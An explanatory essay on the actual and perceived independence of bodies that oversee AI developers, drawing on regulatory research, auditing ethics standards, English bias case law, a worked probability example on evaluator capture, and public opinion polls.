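# Perceived and actual independence of oversight bodies for AI

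## What does it mean for an overseer to be independent, or to look it?

An oversight body for artificial intelligence is any institution that checks AI systems or their makers. It is actually independent to the extent that those with a stake in its verdict do not influence it. Its perceived independence is how independent people believe it to be, which they usually judge from a few outward signs, such as who pays the body and who chose its members. These beliefs can be wrong, so the public may distrust an independent body or trust one that is not. Lawyers, accountants and political scientists have long written about the difference between actual and perceived independence, mostly about judges, company auditors and utility regulators.

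In a hypothetical case, a developer pays a small audit firm £400,000 for an outside opinion on a new model before releasing it. The lead auditor tests the model for two months, looks hard for faults, finds none that matter and passes it. She would have failed it if the evidence had been different, even if that meant losing the client. A journalist then reports who paid for the audit, and most readers conclude that the developer bought the result. They are mistaken, but they know who paid and have no way to see how the auditor made her decision.

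Audit firms are one of several kinds of oversight body. An auditor examines a company or a system against agreed criteria and gives an opinion. A regulator is a public authority with legal power to make rules, monitor companies and punish breaches. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Much of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator who works inside the developer, with access similar to an employee's. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a public authority licenses or designates to check whether AI systems meet set criteria. A review board hears disputes over particular decisions, as Meta's Oversight Board does for posts on the company's platforms. A scientific panel brings researchers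 together to assess the evidence for governments. A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to mirror the population, who study a question and give a judgement.

### Independent of whom?

A claim that an overseer is independent should specify whom it is independent of. The obvious answer is developers, who gain or lose most from the verdict. Governments can have a stake too. A ministry that has promised voters an AI boom, or wants the same models for its army, may prefer a regulator that finds little wrong. A foundation that funds an evaluator can influence which questions the evaluator asks, even if it never interferes with the answers. The influence of an ideological camp is harder to detect in financial records. If every member of a panel already believes that AI threatens humanity, or every member already believes that such fears are hype, the panel's conclusions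 will be predictable even if nobody pressures it. A body is captured when it serves the interests or outlook of those it oversees, or of another faction, instead of the public.

An overseer that distances itself from one party can become closer to another. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes regulators as intermediaries between politicians and regulated firms, and measures independence from each side separately. Maggetti had argued earlier that the two tend to trade off, writing that "An agency cannot be a servant of two masters" (quoted in Hanretty and Koop, 2012, *Shall the law set them free?*). A regulator that relies on industry may therefore have less to fear from ministers. An AI evaluator that turns down developers' money faces a similar trade-off, because it then has to get money from a government or a donor.

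Independence also differs from impartiality, which means judging a case without favour to any side. Independence protects impartiality from outside pressure but does not guarantee it. A tester with no ties to the developer may still despise the company and mark its model down. An engineer employed by the developer may judge the model fairly, though outsiders would have little reason to rely on that. Neither quality implies competence. An independent, impartial evaluator who does not know how to bring out a model's hidden abilities may still pass a dangerous model.

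### Independence on paper and in practice

Actual independence has a formal side and a practical side. Formal independence is the set of protections in a law, charter or contract, such as fixed terms and secure funding. Independence in practice is how far the body decides without outside influence.

Researchers score formal independence by reading statutes. Gilardi's index, as Gilardi and Maggetti describe it, covers how long the head of an agency serves, whether the term is renewable, who appoints and can dismiss the head, who can overturn the agency's decisions, who funds it, whether it controls its own staffing, and which powers it holds. Independence in practice takes more research to measure. Maggetti's indicators include how often people move between the agency and politics or industry, how often the two sides are in contact, whether appointments follow party lines, and whether the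 agency has enough money and organisation to stand up to the firms it regulates.

Regulators' scores for formal and actual independence often differ. Among sixteen European regulators, Gilardi and Maggetti found that Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority had more independence from politicians in practice than on paper. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong legal protection but much less independence in practice. Across the whole group, legal protection accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in actual independence, and they concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. A few clear exceptions are enough to support that conclusion. The sample provides much weaker evidence about the average effect of law, because the estimated slope (0.37, with a standard error of 0.43) is compatible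 with both no effect and a strong one.

Hanretty and Koop studied the same question across seven sectors in seventeen Western European countries, and their results were closer to the lawyers' view. They measured independence in practice by how often an agency's head changed within six months of a change of government, and by how short the heads' average tenure was. Formal independence mattered on this measure, as did the strength of the rule of law in the country and the number of "veto players", the actors whose agreement politicians need before they can reward or punish an agency. The measure is crude, since heads leave for many reasons, and it does not capture the influence of regulated firms. Hanretty and Koop also point out that an agency can be more independent in practice than in law. Drafters in Commonwealth countries, for example, typically give ministers broad powers that they expect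 ministers to use only in unforeseen situations.

Strong legal protection probably makes an overseer more likely to be independent in practice, but does not guarantee it. An AI evaluator's charter or contract is some evidence of how the evaluator will behave, though a reader would still want to know who has left, who has contacted whom, and which unwelcome findings it has published.

### What auditors mean by appearance

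People use "perceived independence" to mean two things. One is the appearance of independence, which is what a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would conclude. This is a standard that one careful person can apply. The other, which is the proper meaning of the term, is what people actually believe, and researchers need surveys and experiments to measure it. In the invented case, perceived independence is low. Whether the auditor also failed the appearance standard depends on facts that the journalist's readers may not have had: how much of the firm's income came from the fee, whether the developer could withhold the fee after a bad result, and who picked the firm.

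Accountants have developed the standard in great detail, with good reason, since the company under audit ordinarily pays the auditor. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the profession's code. ICAEW (2026), the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, has applied a version of the board's October 2025 text, with some additions of its own, since 1 July 2026.

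The IESBA Code requires auditors to have two kinds of independence. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts and circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party would be likely to conclude" that the firm, or a member of its team, had lost integrity, objectivity or professional scepticism. The International Federation of Accountants explains in *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a short guide for practitioners, that an independent mind is not enough by itself because people who rely on an audit report must have confidence that nobody swayed the auditor.

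In the third-party test, an accountant considers whether another person would probably reach the same conclusion after weighing all the relevant facts that the accountant knows, or could reasonably be expected to know. This imagined person need not be an accountant, but has enough knowledge and experience to assess the accountant's conclusions impartially. The obvious weakness is that accountants initially apply the test to themselves.

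ICAEW sorts the dangers into five threats, and the invented AI audit firm could meet every one of them:

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest may sway the auditor's judgement. The developer's fee is half of the firm's yearly income, or the lead auditor owns shares in the company.
- Self-review: auditors have to rely on earlier work of their own or of a colleague, and may not assess it properly. The firm designed the developer's safety tests last year and must now decide whether those tests are any good.
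- Advocacy: an auditor promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers. The firm's director tells legislators, on the developer's behalf, that its models need no further regulation.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work. The lead auditor spent six years at the developer, and her old team built the model.
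- Intimidation: actual or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. The developer hints that a bad report will end the firm's access to its models, and without access the firm has no business.

One circumstance can create several threats. The £400,000 fee creates a self-interest threat, and also an intimidation threat if the developer can hire a more lenient firm next year. IFAC gives an ordinary example of intimidation, in which a chief executive threatens to dismiss the auditors if they ask for extra time to examine overseas transactions.

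After identifying a threat, the auditor judges whether it is acceptable, meaning that the informed third party would probably still find that the auditor complies with the profession's principles. If it is too high, the auditor can remove the circumstance that causes it, apply a safeguard, or decline the work. A common safeguard is a second review by someone knowledgeable and impartial. No safeguard is enough for some ties. IFAC's example is a financial interest in an audit client, which the standards forbid outright. The invented auditor would have to sell her shares or leave the job. Her fee might be acceptable if an outside reviewer checked her work and the developer could not withhold payment.

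The five threats describe ties between an auditor and a client, so they don't fit the ideological camp well. A panel whose members all hold one view of AI risk may have no client, no fee and no earlier work to defend. ICAEW covers that danger separately, in a list of biases that includes groupthink and confirmation bias (giving more weight to information that supports one's existing beliefs). It suggests expert advice, consultation with people who will challenge the judgement, and training as remedies.

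### What judges mean by it

English judges arrived at a similar idea in a case that began with a motorcycle accident. In August 1923, a rider named McCarthy collided with a motorcycle and sidecar. The other rider's solicitors claimed damages from McCarthy, and the police separately prosecuted him for dangerous driving. The deputy clerk at the hearing, who advised the magistrates on the law, was a partner in the same firm of solicitors. He went out with the magistrates while they considered their decision, and they convicted McCarthy and fined him £10. They later swore that they had not consulted the clerk and that he had taken care not to mention the case.

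In *The King v. Sussex Justices, Ex parte McCarthy* (1924), the King's Bench Division accepted that the justices had convicted McCarthy without consulting their clerk, whose firm was acting against McCarthy in a civil claim. The court quashed the conviction anyway, because the clerk's position was enough, whether or not he had used it. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, held that justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done". He would have let the conviction stand if McCarthy's side had known of the clerk's connection and kept quiet about it in the hope of an acquittal.

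Hewart objected to anything that created even a suspicion of interference. Taken literally, that would let any sufficiently suspicious person undo a verdict, so judges had to decide whose suspicion counts. The House of Lords gave the answer that English courts still use in *Porter v Magill* (2001). The person accused of bias in that case was John Magill, the auditor of Westminster City Council's accounts. The council's Conservative leaders had planned to sell more council homes in marginal wards to bring in likely Conservative voters. Magill certified that three councillors and three officers had cost the council about £31 million through wilful misconduct. Before finishing his inquiry, he had announced his provisional views at a televised press conference, beside a stack of binders with his firm's name on them and a security guard who was ostensibly protecting them.

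Lord Hope asked whether "the fair-minded and informed observer, having considered the facts" would see a real possibility of bias. Earlier English judges had asked whether they themselves saw a "real danger" of it, and Australia's High Court had criticised them for giving too little weight to how things looked to the public. Magill had defended himself by writing that he was not biased and that everyone would get a fair hearing, but Lord Hope thought such assurances were unlikely to help. He called the press conference an exercise in self-promotion and agreed with a lower-court judge that a casual observer might have suspected bias. The informed observer, however, would also know that Magill had stressed to the press that his findings were provisional. Magill's later conduct confirmed this, since he made no finding of misconduct against three people he had provisionally blamed. Lord Hope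 therefore found no real possibility of bias.

Magill had two protections that the invented AI auditor lacks. The Audit Commission, a separate public body, appointed him, so the council could not choose its own auditor. Anyone he accused could also have a court rehear the whole matter, and the House of Lords held that this answered the complaint that he had acted as investigator, prosecutor and judge.

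The judges' standard is also easier to fail than the accountants'. An auditor lacks independence in appearance when an informed third party would *probably* conclude that the auditor's objectivity has been compromised, whereas a judge has to stand down when the observer sees a *real possibility* of bias, which may be well short of probable. The accountants' third party has relevant knowledge and experience. The judges' observer, according to a summary of the case law by Oxford Pro Bono Publico, a legal research group, knows what members of the public generally could find out, and is neither complacent nor unduly suspicious. An AI evaluator could meet the accountants' standard and still fail the judges', so saying only that an evaluator "looks independent" leaves the standard unclear.

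Critics doubt that the observer's view differs from the judge's own. Groves (2009), in *The Rule Against Bias*, argues that the observer's objectivity is often a "mirage" and that judges frequently impose their own opinions. Higgins and Levy (*What the Fair Minded Observer Really Thinks About Judicial Impartiality*) surveyed 1,028 people in the United Kingdom and 1,036 in Australia in February 2019 about situations in which a judge might be biased, several of them from real cases. Respondents would disqualify judges much more often than the courts do, especially over financial interests, relationships and ideological beliefs. They were less concerned when a judge shared a characteristic with one of the parties, unless it was religious belief. Support for disqualification fell when the survey supplied facts in the judge's favour, in some cases to a near tie, but often a majority still supported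 it.

Part of the gap therefore comes from missing information, and part seems to come from real disagreement about how a tie affects a person's judgement. An online survey records quick reactions to short descriptions, and Higgins and Levy concede that it is poorly suited to measuring informed opinion. Their results do show that an overseer can pass the observer's test without the public believing it is independent, much as some European courts have strong legal protection but are still doubted by the public.

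### When belief and fact part company

An oversight body may or may not be independent, and people may or may not believe it is, which gives four combinations. Actual and perceived independence are both matters of degree, and developers, legislators and the public may each believe something different about the same body.

| | People believe it is independent | People do not believe it is independent |
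|---|---|---|
| **It is independent** | Deserved trust: people can rely on its verdicts, and do | Wasted independence: its verdicts are sound, and people discount them |
| **It is not independent** | False assurance: people rely on verdicts that an interested party has shaped | Recognised capture: nobody relies on its verdicts, and nobody checks the systems |

In the invented case, the honest auditor's independence is wasted because people suspect auditors in general. Her pass reassures no one, and when she fails a model, the developer can use that suspicion to dismiss the finding. She may also lose perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a body has the right to exercise authority. A regulator in her position could keep every legal power and still find companies and legislators slow to act on its decisions. She also has less incentive to be honest, because honesty still loses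 her clients and no longer earns her a reputation.

False assurance is public confidence in a body that does not deserve it. Hospitals, schools and ministries adopt a model because of a verdict that the developer influenced, and legislators who think a working check exists see no need to create one. This is the hardest of the three failures to correct, because the people who could demand a remedy do not know that anything is wrong. They may find out only when a system fails in use, and may then be angry at honest overseers as well as the captured one.

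When an oversight body is captured and everybody knows it, the public can at least discount its verdicts. But the AI systems still go unchecked, the body keeps the legal mandate and budget that a better one would need, and developers can cite its existence as a reason not to set up another.

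## Why does it matter what the public believes?

Four arguments suggest that public belief matters, even though an overseer can test an AI system, find its faults and sometimes order a remedy without anyone's trust. Three treat belief as a means to better oversight, and the other concerns what overseers owe to the people they are supposed to protect.

### A verdict informs only those who believe it

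People outside a developer can rarely check a frontier model themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that many safety and security details are confidential for good reason and that interpreting them takes expertise. Users, investors, insurers and policymakers therefore depend on someone else's verdict. They learn from it only to the extent that they think it would have been different if the system had been different. If they think it would have been the same regardless, they will decide as they would have without it.

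To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a new system has a 50% chance of being safe. An independent evaluator passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, while a captured evaluator passes every system. The public does not know which kind of evaluator it has.

Out of 2,000 systems, half of them safe, the independent evaluator passes 950 safe ones and 100 unsafe ones. If nobody suspects capture, a pass should make people 90.5% confident (950/1,050) that a system is safe. If they think there is a 50% chance that the evaluator is captured and would pass every system, they should expect it to pass 975 safe and 550 unsafe systems on average, so a pass should make them only 63.9% confident. At 90% suspicion, their confidence after a pass should be 52.2%, barely above the initial 50%. If *s* is the suspected probability of capture, confidence in safety after a pass should be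 (0.95 + 0.05*s*) / (1.05 + 0.95*s*).

Suspicion has no such effect on a fail. The captured evaluator never fails anything, so a fail must come from an independent one, which fails 50 safe systems and 900 unsafe ones. Belief in safety drops to 50/950, or 5.3%, at every level of suspicion short of certainty. The pattern reverses if people suspect a bias against industry, so that the captured evaluator would fail everything:

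| Suspicion of capture | Pro-industry bias: belief after a pass | Pro-industry bias: belief after a fail | Anti-industry bias: belief after a pass | Anti-industry bias: belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% | 5.3% | 90.5% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 63.9% | 5.3% | 90.5% | 35.6% |
| 90% | 52.2% | 5.3% | 90.5% | 47.8% |

If people suspect an evaluator of favouring developers, they will still take its warnings seriously, but its passes will not reassure them. If they suspect it of hostility to developers, its passes will reassure them, but they will discount its warnings. Even fairly mild suspicion can change decisions. A hospital that wants to be 80% sure of a system before buying it would stop relying on passes once it saw more than about a 15% chance that the evaluator was biased towards industry.

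The evaluator's record also affects how much people suspect it of being captured. With these numbers, a person who starts at 50% suspicion should be at 66% after one pass and 78% after two, because captured evaluators pass more systems. In this example, a single fail would clear the evaluator completely. In practice, a published fail is weaker evidence of independence, because a captured evaluator might fail a small company's model while protecting a large client.

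The last step in the argument, from belief to action, is doubtful. A regulator with the power to block a release can do so without public agreement, and a developer's engineers can fix a fault even if the public has a low opinion of the firm that found it. Some audiences can also see more than the public does. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version for everyone else. The argument is most convincing for evaluators who cannot stop a release themselves, and for readers who see only the published version.

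### People cooperate more with authorities they think fair

An oversight body cannot see everything inside a company, so it relies on engineers to report problems, companies to hand over records they could have withheld, and users to describe failures. If people cooperate more with authorities they consider fair, and judge fairness partly by neutrality, a body that seems biased will learn less than one that seems neutral.

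Most of the evidence comes from research on policing by the psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues. In *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015) conclude that perceived legitimacy influences compliance with the law and cooperation with legal authorities at least as much as fear of punishment does. They trace legitimacy to procedural justice, the fair exercise of authority, in which people have a say, decisions are neutral, officers treat people with respect, and people trust the officers' motives. They accept that punishment deters some crime, but note that the measured effects are usually small and depend more on the certainty of punishment than on its severity.

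Critics agree that fair treatment, favourable views of the police and compliance with the law go together, but doubt that one causes the next. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, argue that people's views of the police come from a lifetime of family, community, cultural and historical influences, so a few polite encounters may change little. They particularly doubt that fairer policing would reduce violence and theft, because people accept the laws against these whatever they think of the police. They still think fair treatment is worth having for its own sake. *The limits of procedural justice* adds that decades of research have produced little evidence that fair procedures matter more for cooperation than fair outcomes do.

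Telep later worked on an experiment that gave Tyler's side some support. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) selected 40 high-crime street segments in each of three American cities and randomly divided them into two groups. For nine months, officers with 40 hours of training in procedural justice patrolled one group, and officers with only a half-day course on patrol tactics and record-keeping patrolled the other. Observers who rode along without knowing which officers had the longer training found that those officers listened more, behaved more neutrally and were less often disrespectful. They also made fewer arrests, crime fell relative to the other streets, and residents viewed the police more favorably on harassment and violence.

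The trial is good evidence that training can change how officers behave, and that fairer policing need not mean more crime. It is weaker evidence for the role of belief, since better conduct might reduce crime in other ways, such as by preventing confrontations. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* reports that, in a review of 28 studies of police training, the odds of compliance and cooperation were 1.62 times as high among people who dealt with police in the procedural-justice groups. The estimate for perceived legitimacy was almost as large, at 1.58, but it rested on seven evaluations and was not statistically significant (p = 0.148). Fair treatment therefore seems to increase cooperation, but the review, like the trial, leaves open whether it does so by making people see the authority as legitimate.

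Patrolling streets is very different from evaluating AI, and these studies tested how officers treat people, not how independent they are. A large developer has lawyers who can work out the consequences of refusing to cooperate. It might cooperate more readily with an overseer it has captured than with one it considers neutral. The argument applies better to employees and users, who usually report problems voluntarily and may stay silent if they expect the overseer to side with the company.

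### Distrust can cost a body its support

Legislators, donors and companies fund oversight bodies, and legislators can also give them legal powers or take those powers away. If these sponsors respond to public opinion, and the public will not defend a body it thinks is biased, then a distrusted body could easily lose its budget or mandate even if its work is sound.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good performance does not guarantee perceived legitimacy. Social media is a partial precedent. Its companies let far more people publish and organise, but they faced a legitimacy crisis because the public asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Abiri expects AI systems that work well but lack legitimacy to meet resistance, a regulatory backlash and "governance paralysis".

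The comparison is imperfect, because platforms exercise power themselves, whereas an overseer checks how others use it. The backlash against the platforms also took the form of demands for more oversight, so it is doubtful that sponsors generally respond to distrust by cutting an overseer's support. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture given in March 2009 during the financial crisis, the philosopher Onora O'Neill remarked that she saw little movement to abolish financial audit rather than reform it. She also thought that the usual response to falling trust in institutions was to prescribe even more accountability. Public distrust can therefore lead to new rules and powers for an overseer as well as to cuts.

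An oversight body can also lose support because it is independent. Companies and ministers it has embarrassed have reasons to weaken it, while a captured body may keep its budget because the industry lobbies for it. Public trust probably matters most when someone powerful already wants to get rid of an overseer and has to consider who would object, but the evidence for this is mainly analogies.

### Oversight that people can check

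The remaining argument would hold even if public belief had no effect on safety. It has four premises:

1. AI systems exercise power over people who did not choose them.
2. Those who exercise power over people owe them good enough reasons to judge whether that power is legitimate.
3. Where people cannot assess a system themselves, an overseer's verdict has to stand in for some of those reasons.
4. The verdict can do this only if people can check that the overseer is fit to give it, which includes checking its independence.

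An overseer should be independent and give evidence that it is. One that keeps its funding and methods secret may always be right, but the people affected have to trust it without evidence.

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that people do not choose AI: "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." A person who distrusts AI cannot punish its makers by refusing to buy it, because companies build it into other products and use it to make decisions about people who may never learn of it. Abiri's examples include systems that rank speech, filter job applicants and sort claims. He draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar for the duty to give reasons. Lazar holds that those who design and deploy such systems owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to determine whether they are governed legitimately.

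The claim that people must be able to check the overseer is harder to defend, because most people have neither the time nor the expertise to do so. O'Neill describes how a duty to inform patients can lead hospitals to have them sign consent forms that many cannot understand. The signature protects the doctor but gives the patient no better grounds for trust. An AI evaluator could likewise publish 300 pages of disclosures without giving the public any more reason to trust it.

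Checking an overseer is usually easier than checking a model. A newspaper reader can understand who paid for an audit and whether the client could suppress it, even if she can't understand the test results. Journalists, courts and campaign groups can investigate further on her behalf. Abiri suggests substitutes for a full explanation of an AI system, including published principles, short plain-language letters giving reasons for important decisions, and a way to have a decision reviewed.

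Even if every premise holds, the argument gives more support to the appearance of independence, as accountants and judges use the term, than to perceived independence. An overseer that has published clear and adequate evidence has met its obligation, even if many people still doubt it. People may also be owed more than independence. In Abiri's view, fair procedures at a private body such as Meta's Oversight Board can make decisions less arbitrary, but they don't give a company the right to govern public speech.

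### False assurance and safety-washing

Now suppose the invented evaluator is captured and passes every system, but nobody suspects it. The public would believe that an approved system has a 90.5% chance of being safe. The actual chance would still be 50%, because a pass would provide no information. Hospitals that bought 200 approved systems would expect about 19 to be unsafe, but on average about 100 would be. They would have been better off with no evaluator, because they would have known the chance was 50% and run their own checks.

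The hospitals were not necessarily careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes well-grounded trust, which requires the trusted party to be trustworthy, from justified trust, which sometimes does not require this. A buyer who looked at all the available evidence and found no sign of capture could have been justified in trusting the evaluator and still have been wrong.

The main objection to caring about appearances is that it can encourage "safety-washing", which means making a company or its products look safer than they are, for instance by advertising oversight that has little effect. Overseers who benefit from seeming independent have a reason to work on their image, which is often easier than becoming independent. The arguments about information, cooperation and political support apply whether or not the public's belief is deserved, because a captured body with good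 publicity can also influence buyers, get help from the public and keep its budget.

Developers can gain a lot by hiring an evaluator that only appears independent. Suppose a developer with a safe system can choose between two evaluators. One is independent and publishes its conflicts of interest and past mistakes, so the public puts the chance that it is captured at 50%. The other is captured, but it has a distinguished board and a reassuring website, and nobody suspects it. The independent evaluator has a 95% chance of passing the system, and after a pass the public would put the chance that the system is safe at 63.9%. The captured evaluator is certain to pass it, and the public's estimate would be 90.5%. Even an honest developer therefore has a commercial reason to hire the captured evaluator. A developer with an unsafe system has a much stronger reason, because its chance of passing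 rises from 10% to 100%. If developers choose their own evaluators, the independent one may go out of business partly because it was candid.

People tend to trust an AI system more at first if they hear that a human is overseeing it, so a company can benefit from appointing an overseer who has neither the time nor the authority to intervene. *The limits of procedural justice* raises a similar concern about police tactics for gaining compliance, which need moral and legal scrutiny as well as proof that they work. An unlawful search is no better because an officer politely persuaded someone to accept it. An AI evaluator that invites public comments and then ignores them is using a similar tactic.

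The objection is a good reason for overseers not to aim for high public trust, but it is not a reason to ignore what people believe. Safety-washing does harm only because people act on their beliefs, and they also act on mistaken distrust, for example by ignoring an honest evaluator's findings. The better goal is for people to trust independent bodies and distrust captured ones, which Brundage and colleagues call "well-calibrated trust".

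### Trust should follow trustworthiness

In her TEDx talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill criticises public debate for focusing on increasing trust in general, which she calls a "stupid aim". She would rather have more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. Her example is Bernard Madoff's investors, who trusted too much and gave their savings to a fraudster. She recommends asking whether a person or institution is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Polls cannot establish this, because they record general attitudes, which may have little to do with the evidence.

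In her 2009 lecture, she concludes that audit is not worth having if it encourages trust in the untrustworthy. A good system of accountability has to give institutions an incentive to behave well and give non-experts evidence they can use. She rejects assigning these purposes to different departments, with "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". An AI evaluator that followed this advice would explain its actual work in terms outsiders could understand, rather than leave its reputation to a communications team.

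Evidence has to be simple enough to use and hard enough to fake. O'Neill criticises school league tables because their simplicity depends on doubtful assumptions, such as that exam marks in every subject are equivalent. She also points out that untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, so a captured evaluator will try to produce whatever evidence the public looks for. Her best suggestion is that institutions make themselves vulnerable. She trusts the shop where she buys socks because it takes them back without question, which would be expensive for a shop that sold bad socks. An evaluator could let a rival repeat its tests and publish any disagreement, but a developer's confidentiality rules might not allow it. O'Neill leaves such details to people in each field.

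### Building distrust into the institution

Democratic theorists have a different response, which is to design institutions on the assumption that the people who run them may be incompetent or corrupt. Elections, fixed terms and independent courts all reflect this assumption, and citizens can take the risk of trusting a government partly because they do not have to rely on its good character. Six principles apply the idea to people who oversee AI, whether they supervise individual decisions or audit a system afterwards:

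- Justification: overseers show that they are competent and that their form of oversight works, if possible by testing it.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that none of them depends on repeat business from one developer.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, because it is harder to corrupt a group than one person.
- Limited competence: no institution has unlimited powers, and bodies with similar technical skill check one another.
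- Justiciability and accountability: people can appeal against decisions or go to court, and overseers answer for their failures.
- Transparency: overseers disclose how they work and how well they perform, in a form that ordinary people can absorb.

These principles offer some protection against safety-washing, since most of them restrict what an overseer can do regardless of its image. They also have drawbacks. Rotating auditors makes capture less likely, but a new auditor knows less about the system. Groups can become polarised or amplify their members' errors. Competition between oversight bodies might raise standards if buyers or regulators chose among them, but if developers chose, the bodies might compete to be lenient, as in the example of the two evaluators.

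The principles deal more directly with trustworthiness than with trust. A rule that auditors must rotate does little to reassure people who have never heard of it, and some who have may conclude that auditors cannot be trusted. The principles also require some agreement about what good oversight achieves. Agreement is fairly easy when the aim is to prevent deaths and injuries, but much harder when overseers must decide whether a system treats people fairly.

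### A visible authority instead of explanations

Knowles and Richards doubt that ordinary people should have to judge AI systems, because there are too many of them, people often do not know that they have encountered one, and few could assess it if they did. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Richards compares AI with food, aviation and medicines. Most people do not routinely worry about the safety of these things because they trust that a system regulates them and punishes breaches. Knowles and Richards argue that the public needs a similar system for AI, with expert auditors who have access to proper documentation and the authority to enforce their decisions.

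Their account of how such trust develops comes from sociology. People judge an institution by its symbols (such as a doctor's white coat), the rules it visibly enforces and the power its representatives seem to have. "Facework" is how those representatives show that they follow the institution's rules and answer to its authority. For AI, good facework would include announcing that auditors had found a harmful system and that its developer had withdrawn it. Bad facework would include hiding such cases, or letting every company issue its own safety certificate. This agrees with the invented example, in which publishing a failing result was the best way for an evaluator to reduce suspicion of a pro-industry bias.

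More controversially, Knowles and Richards classify public explanations of how an AI system works as bad facework. Such explanations may imply that people have to understand the technology to protect themselves, and so may reduce trust in the institution that is supposed to protect them. Knowles and Richards predict this loss of trust from their theory but do not test it. Abiri treats explanation as a requirement of legitimacy, but the two positions are closer than they seem. Knowles and Richards want people to be able to challenge AI systems, including in court, and want documentation that records why somebody judged a system good enough to use. Abiri does not require an account of every output.

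Knowles and Richards's proposal is also vulnerable to safety-washing, because a captured body would imitate certificates, public announcements and prominent auditors. In their account, a certificate counts as good facework only if a genuine audit lies behind it, but they do not explain how the public could tell. A captured regulator could punish a few small companies with great publicity and leave the largest developer alone, and people who rely on experts for the technical judgement might not notice.

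## What makes people believe an overseer is independent?

A captured body can copy the outward signs of independence, so it matters which signs people respond to and whether their beliefs are related to how the body behaves. Several pollsters have asked the public what kind of oversight it wants for AI, but much of the research on why people believe an institution is independent concerns courts. Judges resemble AI evaluators in that both give verdicts that somebody powerful may dislike.

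### Whom people say they would trust with AI

Most Americans want someone to oversee advanced AI, but they have no clear favourite for who should do it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults that RAND, a research institute, carried out in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 78% chose 6 or more, and 48% chose 10.

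They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. Respondents chose one answer from the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who named a kind of institution, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

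Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion, but some respondents may have considered every option and trusted none of them. The difference matters to anyone setting up an overseer, because undecided people might come to trust a body that works well, while people who distrust every kind of institution will be harder to persuade. The list had no separate "don't know" option, so the answers don't show how many people are in each group.

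The preference for partnerships is surprising, because most respondents also saw AI as a national contest. Some 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Yet in the researchers' model, each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring raised their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%. It raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 12% and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. Perhaps people who worry about oversight like arrangements in which the partners can watch one another, but the researchers did not ask why.

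The survey is much weaker evidence about auditors, because operating a system is a different job from checking it. Someone might accept a company running its own model as long as somebody else tests it, or trust a government agency to inspect models but strongly object to it running them. Sargent and colleagues asked who should run AI because they thought the public was more attuned to that question than to abstract questions about governance.

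Other pollsters have used the word "independent", and it is very popular. In a 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, 86% of Americans favoured mandatory "independent safety standards" for AI developers, even if they slowed development. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite that figure and a 2025 survey by Fathom, an American non-profit, in which 67% had a positive impression of IVOs, 70% thought them an important first step for AI safety, and 56% would trust "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails.

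Fathom promotes IVOs, and Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations that evaluate AI, so both have an interest in these results. The numbers may still be right, but this interest is a reason for caution about the 67%, because a pollster usually has to explain an unfamiliar idea before asking whether people like it, and the explanation can influence the answer. Fathom ran its survey before any state had enacted the IVO laws that Kalkar and colleagues list, so respondents were judging a description, not an organisation with a record.

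British opinion looks similar. TechRound, a business news site, reports a nationally representative poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In the poll, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. But 84% feared that the government, which would have to create the regulator, would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when it made rules for AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 73% held both views (89 + 84 − 100).

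Poll support for "independent" oversight cannot show that people trust any actual overseer, because respondents only say whether they would like an overseer already described as independent. Few people would ask for a biased regulator. A pollster could test how much the word "independent" matters by asking half the sample about "an independent AI regulator" and the other half about "an AI regulator whose head a minister appoints and whose budget comes from a levy on AI companies". Both phrases could describe the same body, so any gap in support would show how far people were endorsing an ideal.

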